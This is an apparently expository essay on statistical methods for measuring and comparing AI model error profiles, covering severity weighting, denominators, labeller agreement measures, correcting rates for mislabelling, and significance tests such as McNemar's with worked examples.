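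Dividing by word count assumes that readers tolerate errors in proportion to length. *Preliminary Stage*, a tutorial on MQM, notes that 5 minor errors in 500 words lower the score as much as 100 in 10,000. Lommel and colleagues quote a large buyer of translations who found this scaling too harsh on short texts and too lenient on long ones. This buyer would fail a one-page sample for one major mistranslation and a seven-page sample for three or four, rather than seven.

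Lommel and colleagues propose a scoring curve on which the number of acceptable errors grows more slowly than the length of the text. They base it on surveys of quality specialists, but they recommend telling respondents not to scale their answers in proportion to length, and that instruction could partly cause the slower growth. The buyer's experience is stronger evidence for the problem than for this particular curve.

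Dividing by length also causes problems for very short texts. *LQM* (2026), a translation study with the same multipliers for minor, major and critical errors, divides by the length of the translation and doesn't let a score fall below zero. One critical error lowers the score of a 250-word text to 90 and of a 25-word sentence to 0, so a second critical error in the sentence wouldn't change its score.

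### Weighting errors by severity

Severity weights can change which error type seems most important. Data-type confusions are the most common error in the readable book records, with four labels. But suppose a false value, whether wrong or hallucinated, counts for 5 points because it may go unnoticed, and any other error counts for 1 because a program can find and often repair it. The three wrong values then account for 15 of the 32 points, the two hallucinated values for 10, the data-type confusions for 4 and the missing fields for 3.

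These weights are a judgement about harm, and they can determine which setup scores higher. Tenckhoff and colleagues award 10 points for a perfect output and deduct 1 for each wrong value or extra field, 2 for each missing key or value, and 15 for each failed output. Applying these weights to their totals gives 34,026 points with the schema only in the prompt and 53,200 when software also enforced it. If the deduction for a failed output were less than about 2.9 points, the prompt-only setup would score higher.

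Researchers sometimes try several weights before settling on one. In translation, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) set the weight of a minor error at 1, tried values from 1 to 10 for a major error, and chose 5. It gave a weight of 25 to a segment that was not a translation at all.

Dividing by length can undo the effect of a severity weight, because a long text dilutes even a serious error. *ParseBench-2* (Doulcet, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for programs that convert pages into text and tables. Changing $4,200 to $4,700 barely affects a long page's similarity score but could badly mislead a reader. *ParseBench-2* therefore requires a single critical error to lower an otherwise correct page's score by at least 10 points out of 100, whatever the page's length. A major error must lower it by at least 5, and a harmless difference in presentation must not lower it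 at all.

For most of their tests, Doulcet and colleagues use the lower of two numbers as the final score. One measures how much of the content the program recovered, and the other starts at 100 and loses points for each error detected, so a program can't make up for a false amount by getting the rest of the page right. In tests with deliberately altered pages, the new formatting score fell as much as required for 96% of critical errors, compared with 5% for the previous version. The researchers had tuned the new score to meet these targets, so the result shows that it works as designed but doesn't show that the targets are right. They describe the severity levels as expert judgement, and they store the detected errors separately from the penalties so that others can apply their own weights.

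Evaluators who use weights should also publish the unweighted counts. A total of 25 points could mean one critical error or 25 minor ones, and readers can't tell which from the total alone.

### Choosing a denominator

A simple way to choose the divisor is to ask what the reader will multiply the rate by. A company that plans to process 10,000 invoices needs the rate per output to estimate how many will need attention. A library with 5,000 books whose descriptions give no page count needs the hallucination rate per field missing from the source. An editor who pays for corrections by length needs errors per 1,000 words. If the reader has a fixed set of failures and wants to know where to start, each error type's share of them is enough.

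When the readers are unknown, the best default is to report each count with its opportunities and the number of outputs affected. For the ten book records, that takes one small table:

| Error type | Errors | Opportunities checked | Rate | Outputs affected | Fields that nobody could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malformed output | 2 | 10 outputs | 20% | 2 | – |
| Missing field | 3 | 27 fields with a value in the source | 11.1% | 2 | 7 |
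| Hallucinated value | 2 | 5 fields on which the source is silent | 40% | 2 | 1 |
| Wrong value | 3 | 24 fields with a value in both source and output | 12.5% | 3 | Up to 7 |
| Data-type confusion | 4 | 26 values in the output | 15.4% | 3 | Up to 8 |

The evaluator should also state the number of failed outputs, which is eight here. Readers can't work it out from the "outputs affected" column, which adds up to 12 because some outputs contain more than one type of error.

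## How reliably can people and models assign the labels?

The 11.1% rate of missing fields in the book records is right only if the three fields counted as missing really are missing. A program can check this against the reference. For an error type such as "misread the request", someone has to read the output and judge whether it occurred.

Evaluators usually test their labels by having two people, or a person and a model, label the same outputs independently. If two careful labellers often disagree, the counts depend on which of them assigned the labels, but even high agreement doesn't prove that the labels are right.

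### Agreement on one label

Raw agreement is the percentage of outputs on which two labellers give the same answer. It is misleading for rare types, because the labellers will agree on most outputs simply by both saying no. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the raw agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if each labeller applied the label to the same number of outputs but chose them at random. If one labeller applies the label to a proportion *a* of outputs and the other to a proportion *b*, then *p*ₑ = *ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*).

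Suppose two people check 100 outputs for a common error type and a rare one, and disagree four times about each.

| | Common type | Rare type |
|---|---|---|
| Both apply the label | 48 | 2 |
| Only the first person applies it | 2 | 2 |
| Only the second person applies it | 2 | 2 |
| Neither applies it | 48 | 94 |
| **Raw agreement** | **96%** | **96%** |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 92.3% |
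| **Kappa** | **0.92** | **0.48** |

The rare type's lower kappa partly reflects real disagreement, because the two people agree on only two of the six outputs to which either of them gave that label. But the figure is also unstable. If three of each person's four labels had matched instead of two, kappa would have been 0.74. If one person had applied the label twice and the other never, kappa would have been 0 despite 98% agreement.

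One adjusted version, PABAK, avoids this instability by using 2*p*ₒ − 1, which gives 0.92 for both types. But that score doesn't show that the labellers mostly disagree about where the rare error occurs. F1, with one person's labels as the reference, shows this better because it leaves out the outputs that neither person marked as having the error. It is 0.96 for the common type and 0.50 for the rare one. Reporting the four counts is better still, since readers can calculate any of these measures from them.

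In *AlphaDiana*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and two people label 42 failed attempts at reasoning tasks with 17 overlapping error types. Each labeller made 714 yes-or-no decisions, one for each error type on each attempt. The model agreed with the people on 88.0% of decisions on average, with a kappa of 0.538. The two people agreed with each other on 86.8%, with a kappa of 0.472. The margins of error overlap, so these results don't show that the model is more reliable than a person.

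The published figures imply that the two people applied 91 and 117 labels, with only 57 in common. Most decisions were "no", so a labeller who never reported any error would have agreed with them about 85% of the time. The model's average agreement combines two very different results. Of its 120 labels, it shared 88 with one person and 50 with the other, which gives kappas of about 0.69 and 0.38.

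### Agreement can vary widely between types

A single kappa for a whole list of error types can hide the ones that labellers can't apply consistently. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning*, a model sorted 30,000 outputs into six categories. Two people labelled 300 of the outputs and agreed on 93.0%, with a kappa of 0.906. In a separate check of 600 outputs, two model judges agreed on 71.3%.

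| Category | Meaning | Kappa, two people | Raw agreement, two models | Outputs in the models' check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No Failure | Right answer, sound reasoning | 0.852 | 90.3% | 227 |
| Hollow Convergence | Right answer, incomplete reasoning | 0.723 | 82.2% | 73 |
| Shortcut Collapse | Skipped or unjustified steps | 1.000 | 80.6% | 155 |
| Premise Hijacking | Sound reasoning from a false assumption | 1.000 | 38.8% | 85 |
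| Overcounting | Needless steps after a correct result | 1.000 | 7.7% | 13 |
| Confidence Snowballing | One early error that spreads | 1.000 | 0.0% | 36 |

The two people disagreed 21 times, always about whether a correct answer came with enough reasoning. The models did fairly well on that question but didn't agree on a single case of Confidence Snowballing. Some of the perfect kappas may be based on very few examples. If Overcounting was as rare among the 300 outputs as in the models' check, the two people saw only six or seven cases of it.

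The kappa of 0.906 shows that people can apply the categories consistently, but the model that labelled all 30,000 outputs may not have applied them the same way. This matters for one of the study's main findings, that compression reduced Confidence Snowballing from 15.8% of one small model's wrong answers to almost none. The study treats its results for Confidence Snowballing and Overcounting as less certain.

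### Agreement on several labels at once

In multi-label coding, if one person chooses {missing, type} and the other chooses {missing}, an exact comparison counts this as complete disagreement, although they agree that a field is missing. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, introduced a measure that gives partial credit. MASI similarity is the product of two numbers:

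- **Overlap:** the number of labels in both sets divided by the number in either.
- **Relation:** 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label that the other lacks, and 0 if they share nothing.

The similarity of {missing, type} and {missing} is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. For {missing, type} and {missing, value}, it is 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. MASI distance is 1 minus the similarity.

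Krippendorff's alpha uses these distances to measure agreement across all the outputs:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

*D*ₒ is the average distance between the sets that different labellers gave to the same output. *D*ₑ is the average distance between any two of the sets, whichever outputs they came from. As with kappa, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give. Here is a small example:

| Output | First person | Second person | MASI distance |
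|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | missing, type | missing | 2/3 |
| 2 | missing | missing | 0 |
| 3 | type | type | 0 |
| 4 | value | type, value | 2/3 |

The average distance in the last column is 1/3. The eight sets form 28 possible pairs, with an average distance of 0.758, so alpha is 1 − 0.333/0.758 = 0.56. If any difference between two sets counted as complete disagreement, alpha would be 0.42.

Alpha also works with more than two labellers, or when some labellers skipped outputs. But it doesn't show which error type causes the disagreements, so evaluators need the agreement results for each label too. MASI treats all types as equally different, although confusing a missing field with an empty one may matter less than confusing a missing field with a false value.

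Passonneau notes that the level of agreement needed depends on how the data will be used. A developer looking for faults to investigate can use labels that would be too unreliable for a published comparison.

### Agreement on the answer but not the error

Beesetty had native speakers of all eleven languages in the study check the inspector model's labels. The reviewers, one per language, checked a total of 179 outputs, each shown with its question and reference answer. They judged whether the answer was right and, if it was wrong, whether the output identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. This second question was the plain-language test for Compositional Collapse.

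On whether the answer was right, the reviewers and the inspector agreed on 97.8% of outputs, with a kappa of 0.932. They disagreed on only four, and in each case the text was incomplete. They agreed much less about Collapse in the 142 outputs that the reviewers considered wrong:

| | Reviewer: Collapse | Reviewer: not Collapse |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspector: Collapse** | 38 | 56 |
| **Inspector: not Collapse** | 14 | 34 |

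The inspector and the reviewers agreed on 72 of the 142 outputs, or 50.7%. The inspector applied the label to 66.2% of the outputs and the reviewers to 36.6%, so they would be expected to agree on 45.7% by chance. Kappa is therefore (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or 0.093 when calculated from the unrounded values.

The category might have been too vague for anyone to apply, or the inspector might have been applying it in an unusual way. To find out, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language label the same 142 outputs without seeing the earlier labels. This second group marked 21 outputs as unclear. On the other 121, the two groups had a kappa of 0.659 with each other, while neither had a kappa above 0.094 with the inspector. Counting every unclear case as Collapse lowers the kappa between the two groups to 0.467, which is still far higher than either group's kappa with the inspector.

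Comparing the inspector with another model would have given a more reassuring result. On the same 121 outputs, DeepSeek-V4-Pro had a kappa of 0.333 with the inspector but at most 0.090 with either group of people. Both models received the same prompt, so they may have misread the category in the same way.

Beesetty then gave the inspector model the reviewers' instructions word for word. On the 106 outputs where the model and both groups of people gave a definite label, its kappa with the second group rose from 0.147 to 0.636. The model also stopped applying the Collapse label too often. It applied the label to 44.3% of these outputs, close to the 40.5% and 42.1% of the 121 outputs that the two groups of people labeled Collapse.

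The original prompt differed from the reviewers' instructions in four ways:

- It counted details that the model had invented as well as those it had noticed.
- It asked for evidence of every failure category.
- It gave no example.
- It told the inspector to judge the output against the reference answer.

The experiment changed all four together, so it doesn't show which mattered most. The two groups of people had also seen the same example, which may have helped them agree with each other.

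### Faulty questions behind the disagreements

With its original prompt, the inspector applied the Collapse label 1.81 times as often as the first reviewers. Beesetty found that much of the difference involved the two puppy problems, whose Bengali and Chinese translations omitted the words "with spots".

| Outputs included | Number | Inspector found Collapse | Reviewers found Collapse | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
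| All | 142 | 94 | 52 | 1.81 |
| Without the puppy problems in Bengali and Chinese | 110 | 67 | 48 | 1.40 |
| Without the puppy problems in any language | 85 | 48 | 41 | 1.17 |

The faulty translations don't explain the whole excess, because the inspector also found more Collapse in the puppy problems with correct translations. But 21 of those 25 outputs were in Telugu, and Beesetty was the Telugu reviewer, so this is weak evidence about how other people would label the outputs.

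The last row also shows that similar totals can hide disagreement about individual outputs. The inspector found 48 cases and the reviewers found 41, but their kappa was only 0.180. Totals can also look similar because the sample is too easy. When Beesetty had results from only six languages, the inspector and the reviewers found Collapse at nearly the same rate (62.1% and 58.6%). The first reviews to come back covered the languages in which the models performed best.

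Other translations had faults too. In one English problem, eight apartments are vacant in each of five complexes, but in the Chinese version every apartment is vacant, which changes the answer from 40 to 500. Beesetty found this by comparing the numbers in each translation. That check can't detect the loss of "with spots", because the number of puppies stays the same. Only the disagreement between the inspector and the reviewers drew attention to those questions.

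### When the person is wrong

Agreement with a person is a poor test if the person can't see the error. To check the program that classified schema failures, Verma labelled two samples by hand. For the first sample, the screen showed the program's label, and Verma agreed with it on 140 of 144 failures (97.2%). For the second, a sample of 100 different failures, the label was hidden and agreement fell to 69.0%.

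The second check covered only fences, length violations and broken patterns. Verma had agreed with the program on 82 of 85 failures of these three types in the first check, so a harder mix of types doesn't explain the drop. Seeing the program's answer probably influenced the earlier labels, although Verma had also consulted an AI assistant in that round.

| Program's label | Agreement in the blind check | What happened in the disagreements |
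|---|---|---|
| Fence | 34 of 40 | Verma labelled the fault inside the fence in 4 cases and marked 2 as ambiguous |
| Broken pattern | 23 of 30 | Verma chose another type in all 7 cases |
| Length violation | 12 of 30 | Verma couldn't confirm from the screen that the text was too long in any of the 18 cases |

Verma checked all 31 disagreements against the validator's records and the original outputs, and found that the program had followed its definitions every time. Agreement on length was low because a reader can't easily tell that a text has 417 characters when the limit is 400, particularly on a screen that shortens long outputs. But Verma wrote the program and was the only labeller, so the check doesn't show whether other people would interpret the definitions the same way.

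Models acting as labellers can also lack the evidence they need. *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents* (Liu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) used rules to sort failed agent runs into seven types, then asked three models to label 150 of the runs independently. At least two models agreed on 88% of the runs.

However, two of the types depended on error flags that the models couldn't see. The models never chose either type, although the rules had assigned them to 45 of the 150 runs. Among the runs that the rules had assigned to the other five types, the models' majority choice, where there was one, matched the rules 77% of the time. The 88% is also less impressive than it sounds, because three labellers choosing at random among five types would produce a majority 52% of the time.

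### Improving agreement with clearer rules

Labellers often disagree because the instructions don't define the boundaries between types. In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) sorted failures described in research papers and on GitHub into 65 types. They also recorded the stage at which each failure arose, the ability involved, and whether the agent or something outside it was responsible. In a pilot, kappa was only about 0.3 to 0.4.

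They then refined the definitions, the forms for extracting evidence, and the rules for borderline cases. For example, choosing a bad tool while planning is a planning failure, but calling the right tool with malformed inputs is an execution failure. In a later check by two people, kappa for the failure type was 0.65 on 150 GitHub failures and 0.72 on 80 failures from papers. For the other three kinds of label, kappa ranged from 0.61 to 0.79.

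This is a clear improvement, but the clearer rules may not explain all of it, because the pilot and the final check used different failures and different pairs of labellers.

For the GitHub failure types, a model's labels agreed with the first person's more closely (0.81) than the second person's labels did (0.65), possibly because Li and colleagues used software, including a model, to propose candidate labels during the original work, while the second person saw no model output. As in Verma's first check, the suggestions may have made agreement look better than it would have with independent labelling.

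### Correcting a rate for labelling errors

If an evaluator knows how often a labeller makes mistakes, it is possible to correct the total without relabelling every output. This takes two numbers. Sensitivity is the proportion of outputs with the error that receive the label. Specificity is the proportion of outputs without the error that correctly don't receive it. The observed rate combines real cases with false alarms:

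observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Suppose a model labels 20% of outputs as containing a hallucinated value, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The corrected rate is 0.1/0.7, or 14.3%. In 1,000 outputs, about 143 contain a hallucinated value. The model labels 114 of these, misses 29, and wrongly labels 86 of the other 857, which makes 200 labels.

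False alarms matter most for rare error types. If only 2% of outputs contained a hallucinated value, the same model would flag 11.4% of outputs, and about 86% of those flags would be wrong.

To estimate sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator needs a random sample of outputs with trusted labels. A random sample contains few examples of a rare type, so evaluators often check equal numbers of outputs with and without the label instead. In the example above, checking 100 of each would find about 57 real cases among the labelled outputs and 4 among the unlabelled ones. Those counts give a sensitivity of 93% and a specificity of 69%, but both estimates are wrong because the sample contains far too many labelled outputs.

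The evaluator should instead weight each group by its share of all outputs. The model labelled 20% of outputs and left 80% unlabelled, so the true rate is about 0.2 × 0.57 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 14.6%, close to the exact answer.

### When the correction fails

The formula stops working when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1, because the labeller then does little better than chance and the denominator is close to zero. If the first reviewers' labels are the reference, Beesetty's inspector has a sensitivity of 0.73 (38/52) and a specificity of 0.38 (34/90). The denominator is only 0.11, so a change of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by about nine points.

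The inspector found evidence of Collapse in 76.4% of all 1,546 failures, which the formula turns into an impossible 131%. Beesetty also chose the outputs for review partly by the inspector's labels, so those outputs can't provide reliable estimates of sensitivity and specificity for the whole collection. The formula can also give a negative result. With a specificity of 0.9, this happens whenever the observed rate is below 10%, the minimum that false alarms alone should produce.

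Small errors in estimating specificity can also change the corrected rate substantially. In the example with an observed rate of 20%, the corrected rate is 7.7% if specificity is 0.85 and 20% if it is 0.95. Sensitivity matters less here, since values of 0.7 and 0.9 give corrected rates of 16.7% and 12.5%. Evaluators should therefore check plenty of outputs that don't contain the error, and report a range for the corrected rate.

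Correcting the counts also requires the labeller's accuracy to be similar across the outputs. Beesetty's figures imply that the inspector's specificity was about 24% on the puppy problems and 52% on the others. A single correction for all the problems would remove too many labels from some and too few from others.

In single-label coding, wrongly assigning one error type also leaves the correct type unassigned. So correcting each type's count separately isn't enough, and the evaluator needs to know how often each true type receives each possible label.

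Finally, the formula assumes that the reference labels are right. The program's count of length violations was accurate, so Verma would have made it wrong by correcting it to match the blind hand labels.

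## When does a difference between two error profiles mean something?

Two counts can differ by chance even when every label is right. If one model hallucinates a value in 18 outputs and another in 12, the test set may happen to include a few more inputs that are hard for the first model. A significance test gives a p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the models don't really differ. But the best-known test for tables of counts doesn't work when error types overlap.

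### Why the usual test fails

Pearson's chi-squared test compares each count in a table with the count expected if every row had the same mix of columns:

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Converting χ² to a p-value assumes that each item falls in exactly one cell and that the items are independent. An output with both a missing field and a wrong value breaks the first assumption, because it is counted in two cells.

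The χ² test assumes that errors are independent, and counting fields instead of records can violate that assumption. Suppose two models make 50 mistakes each. Model A misplaces 30 records and omits 20, and model B does the reverse. Then χ² is 4.0 and p is about 0.046. If each record has four fields and the evaluator counts fields, the counts and χ² all become four times as large, and p falls to 0.00006, although there is no new evidence.

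Statisticians know this problem from surveys that ask people to choose all the answers that apply. *Testing for Association in Contingency-Tables with Multiple Column Responses* (Loughin and Scherer, 1998) proposed tests for such data. *Modeling a Categorical Variable Allowing Arbitrarily Many Category Choices* (Agresti and Liu, 1999) reanalysed one of their examples, which examined whether Kansas farmers' answers about where they got veterinary information depended on education. The 262 farmers gave 453 answers.

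The ordinary test on those 453 answers gives a χ² of about 14 and a p-value of about 0.60, which suggests no difference. Valid tests, which treat each farmer as one observation, give p-values between 0.03 and 0.14. The ordinary test compares only each source's share of the answers, so it misses differences in how many answers people gave. Farmers with a four-year degree named 1.5 sources on average, and those who had finished only high school named almost 2. Similarly, if model B made twice as many errors of every type as model A, the ordinary test would give a χ² of 0.

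Even a test designed for these data can give different results depending on how the table is set up. Loughin and Scherer's statistic is 20.85 if the table counts the sources each farmer uses, but 9.98 if it counts the sources each farmer doesn't use. One method of calculating p-values gives 0.049 for the first table and 0.105 for the second. Both tables contain the same information, so Agresti and Liu recommend tests that give the same result either way.

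### When the types are exclusive

The ordinary test is easier to defend when each failed output has exactly one type. *Evaluating Structured Output Robustness of Small Language Models for Open Attribute-Value Extraction*, the study of clinical notes, sorts each failure into one of two types. An "extraction error" means the program finds no structured object, usually because the model has repeated itself endlessly. A "malformed output" is one the program can't parse.

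The study measures the strength of each association with Cramér's V:

*V* = √(χ² / (*n* × (*k* − 1)))

Here *n* is the number of items and *k* is the number of rows or columns, whichever is smaller. *V* ranges from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association).

| Factor | Extraction errors as a share of failures | χ² | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model size | Small 19.0%, medium 21.0%, large 2.4% | 45.52 | 0.18 |
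| Prompt | Extract everything 2.4%, extract one kind of information 45.5% | 420.62 | 0.54 |

The failures still aren't independent. With seven models, three formats and four prompts, each of the roughly 105 notes contributes up to 84 outputs, and a note that causes one model to fail may well cause another to fail. If this made χ² ten times too large, the corrected value for the prompt would be 42, which is still very strong evidence. For model size it would be 4.6, with a p-value of about 0.10.

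The change in shares also overstates the rise in extraction errors. The published success rates imply that about 43% of outputs failed with the broad prompt and 7% with the narrow ones. Extraction errors therefore rose from about 1% to 3% of all outputs, while malformed outputs fell from about 41% to 4%. The profile changed mainly because the narrow prompts prevented most malformed outputs.

### One test for each type

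When error types overlap, the simplest valid approach is to test each type separately. Each output either has that type of error or doesn't, so it appears only once in each test.

If both models received the same inputs, the evaluator should compare them input by input. Suppose two models fill in records from the same 200 sources:

| | B hallucinates a field | B doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| **A hallucinates a field** | 40 | 18 |
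| **A doesn't** | 6 | 136 |

McNemar's test uses only the inputs on which the models differ, as Fay (2020) explains in *Exact McNemar's Test and Matching Confidence Intervals*. If *b* is the number of inputs where only A makes the error and *c* the number where only B does, the statistic is

(*b* − *c*)² / (*b* + *c*) = (18 − 6)² / 24 = 6.0

and p is about 0.014. An ordinary comparison of A's 58 hallucinating outputs with B's 46 gives a p-value of 0.17, because it ignores the fact that the same 40 inputs defeated both models.

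An evaluator who tests five error types at the usual significance threshold of 0.05 has five chances of a false positive. If the tests were independent and the models didn't differ, there would be a 23% chance of at least one p-value below 0.05. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives 0.05/5 = 0.01 here, so the result of 0.014 isn't significant. The correction is valid however much the types overlap, though it can be stricter than necessary.

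Failing the test doesn't show that the models are equally good. The best estimate is still that A hallucinates a field on 6 percentage points more of the inputs. If the split had been 19 to 5 instead of 18 to 6, p would have been about 0.004 and the result would have passed.

For small counts, evaluators should use the exact version of the test, which gives a p-value of 0.023 for the 18 to 6 split. The exact test also shows when an error type is too rare to test. If the models differ on fewer than eight inputs, the p-value can't fall below 0.01, even if every difference favours the same model.

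Bonferroni becomes very strict with hundreds of comparisons. *Cross-Lingual Steering for Figurative Language Generation* (2026) ran exact McNemar tests on about 500 shared prompts each, with 408 comparisons in its main analysis. Bonferroni would have required p-values below about 0.00012. The study instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg method, which is designed to limit the proportion of false positives among the results declared significant.

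This method sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest and compares the *k*th with a limit of 0.05 × *k*/*m*. The largest p-value at or below its limit counts as significant, and so do all the smaller ones. Suppose the five error types have p-values of 0.004, 0.014, 0.025, 0.20 and 0.60. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three results pass, including the 0.014 that failed under Bonferroni. This method may suit a developer looking for problems to investigate, but a published claim about one particular error type needs the stricter standard.

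### Resampling whole inputs

McNemar's test needs one yes-or-no result per model for each input. Often there are several, because a model ran more than once or retried after a failure. Verma handles this with a bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly drawing new samples from the existing data:

1. Draw questions at random until there are as many as in the original set. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
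2. For each question drawn, include every run and attempt that belongs to it.
3. Calculate the failure rate, or an error type's share of the failures.
4. Repeat this 2,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

An evaluator can compare two models on shared inputs by resampling the inputs, including both models' outputs for each input drawn, and calculating the difference in each resample. Each output keeps all its labels, so overlapping error types cause no difficulty.

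Treating repeated attempts as independent usually makes an interval too narrow, but in Verma's data it can make one too wide. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on 66.1% of attempts, with a bootstrap interval of 64.9% to 67.3%. Treating its 1,329 attempts as independent would widen the interval to about 63.5% to 68.6%. Verma explains that each failure leads to another attempt, so failures and attempts rise together within a question.

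Resampling can't make up for an unrepresentative set of questions. Verma used the first questions in each dataset rather than a random selection, so the intervals describe only how much the results vary among those questions.

### Testing all the types together

Sometimes we only need to know whether two profiles differ at all, not which error types differ. Tests for "choose all that apply" surveys check whether each answer is equally common across groups. One test calculates χ² separately for each answer and adds the results. For the Kansas farmers, the five values add up to 30.8. These values aren't independent, so Agresti and Liu used a bootstrap to find the p-value, which was 0.062 with one way of resampling and 0.114 with another.

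A Bonferroni correction is cautious and takes less work. Multiplying the smallest of the five p-values, about 0.027, by five gives 0.136.

These tests assume that the groups contain different people, so they suit two models that received different inputs. Klingenberg and Agresti, in *Multivariate Extensions of McNemar's Test for Drug Safety Evaluations*, describe drug trials in which the same patients take both treatments and can have several side effects from each. This is closer to the case of two models that received the same inputs, where each model can make several types of error on one input.

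A permutation test is one way to analyse such data. For each input, a program swaps the two models' complete sets of labels with probability one half. It then adds up the McNemar statistics for all the error types and repeats the process thousands of times. The p-value is the proportion of repetitions in which the total is at least as large as the total from the original data. Touloumis, in *Improved Multivariate Extensions of McNemar's Test*, warns of difficulties with sparse or imbalanced data, which are common when some errors are rare.

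Evaluators may also want to know which features of a source go with which errors. A source can be long, handwritten and full of tables at once, so the features overlap too. Koziol and Bilder (2014), in *MRCV*, describe software for this kind of problem and apply it to answers from 279 pig farmers, who could choose more than one way of storing waste and more than one contaminant they tested for. Of the 12 pairs of a storage method and a contaminant, 6 have a p-value below 0.05 when tested separately, but only 3 remain significant after a Bonferroni correction.

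### Failures on different inputs

A profile of failures describes only the inputs on which a model failed, and these differ between models. The better model has usually solved the easy inputs, so its remaining failures come from harder ones. In this invented example, missing fields occur only with long sources:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on 100 short sources | 40 | 5 |
| Failures on 100 long sources | 40 | 40 |
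| Outputs with a missing field | 30 | 30 |
| Missing fields as a share of failed outputs | 37.5% | 66.7% |

B leaves information out exactly as often as A. It seems much more likely to do so because it makes fewer mistakes on short sources, which raises the share of omissions among its failed outputs. A significance test on the failed outputs would not reveal this, because the difference in shares is real. It would be wrong to explain that difference by how the models handle the same material.

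An evaluator can check whether two models fail in the same way on equally hard material by comparing their errors on the inputs that both models got wrong. The result applies only to those harder inputs.

Developers create a similar problem when they test a new version only on the old version's failures. The new version can't do worse than the old one on these inputs, and it may get some of them right by chance. Developers also won't see any new errors it makes on other inputs.

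### Three models with similar failure rates

Verma's results include both well-supported and weakly supported differences between profiles. The brackets show 95% bootstrap intervals.

| Model | Failure rate | Most common failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16.0% (11.9–20.0) | Returned the schema | 72.5% (58.8–87.2) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15.7% (10.2–21.5) | Text too long | 64.3% (48.1–80.8) |
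| GPT-4o mini | 13.6% (8.0–19.7) | Broken pattern | 66.7% (45.7–83.3) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.9% (2.7–7.4) | Text too long | 76.9% (53.8–100) |

The first three models answered the same 50 questions with the same schema and prompt, so different inputs don't explain why their most common error types differ. Retries don't explain it either, since each model's most common type stays the same when only first attempts count. The models also differ in how often they returned the schema across all first attempts at writing the final answer. GPT-4o did so in 29 of 70, GPT-4o mini in 8 of 70, and Sonnet 4.6 in none of 50.

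These profiles still depend on the schema. When Verma reran Sonnet 4.6 with higher length limits, broken patterns rose from 25% to 58% of its failures. They occurred in about 4% of attempts both times, and became the most common failure only because the length violations had disappeared.

Profiles can also change with the task. Claude Sonnet 5 failed at almost the same rate on general-knowledge questions (21.6%) and financial ones (21.1%). Markdown fences accounted for 35 of its 43 failures on the general questions but only 6 of 24 on the financial ones. Length violations were the most common type on the financial questions, with 10.

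Each failure has only one label, so an ordinary chi-squared test is a reasonable rough check. It gives 20.6 for fences against all other types, which is far too large to be due to chance, even allowing for some dependence between attempts. Hidden errors don't explain the difference, because few of Sonnet 5's fences hid another error. A buyer who saw only the general-knowledge results would therefore misjudge how Sonnet 5 fails on financial questions.

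The evidence for Opus 4.8's profile is much weaker. Its most common error type accounts for 10 of only 13 failures (76.9%), so the interval runs from 53.8% to 100%. All 10 came from the financial questions. The model failed only twice on the general questions, both times by breaking a pattern.

The same 265 attempts are enough to estimate Opus's failure rate fairly precisely. As models improve, evaluators need more inputs to learn how the models fail. At a failure rate of 4.9%, collecting 100 failures would take about 2,000 attempts.

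Small groups also tend to produce the largest differences. Verma looked for the largest difference in any error type's share between two groups of failures. Among groups with at least 20 failures, it was 72.9 percentage points. Without that minimum, it was 97.5, because two groups with 4 and 5 failures contained only broken patterns. Verma treats these maximum differences as secondary results because they are "selected to be extreme".

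### Two versions of Gemini

Ashury-Tahan and colleagues used their 17 error categories to compare Gemini 1.5 Flash with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored 4.8% higher on average across a group of benchmarks. They charted the difference in the number of errors in each category and concluded that Pro made "significantly" fewer computation and incomplete-reasoning errors. They suggest that Pro may be worth its higher price for tasks involving calculation.

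The comparison has some strengths. It uses benchmarks that both models were run on, covers all their failures rather than a sample, and compares numbers of errors rather than shares.

The paper reports no significance test for its comparison of Flash and Pro. If the models didn't differ in any category, 17 independent tests at the usual 0.05 threshold would have a 58% chance of producing at least one false positive. A Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to about 0.003. Suppose Flash alone made a certain error on 60 questions and Pro alone made it on 40. McNemar's statistic would be 4.0, with a p-value of 0.046, so the difference of 20 questions would be significant at the usual threshold but not at the corrected one.

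Pro also failed less often overall, so it would probably have made fewer computation errors even if its error profile were the same as Flash's. To show that Pro improved particularly at calculation, the researchers would need evidence that computation errors fell by a larger proportion than the other errors.

Counting each failure only under its first major error also makes profiles harder to compare. If Flash misreads a question and then miscalculates, its failure is not counted as a computation error, but if Pro reads the same question correctly and makes the same miscalculation, its failure is. Changes in the number of computation errors can therefore reflect changes in earlier steps. The diagnoses are also somewhat unstable. When Ashury-Tahan and colleagues reworded the prompt and checked 100 pairs of labels by hand, the labels in 25% of the pairs described different errors.

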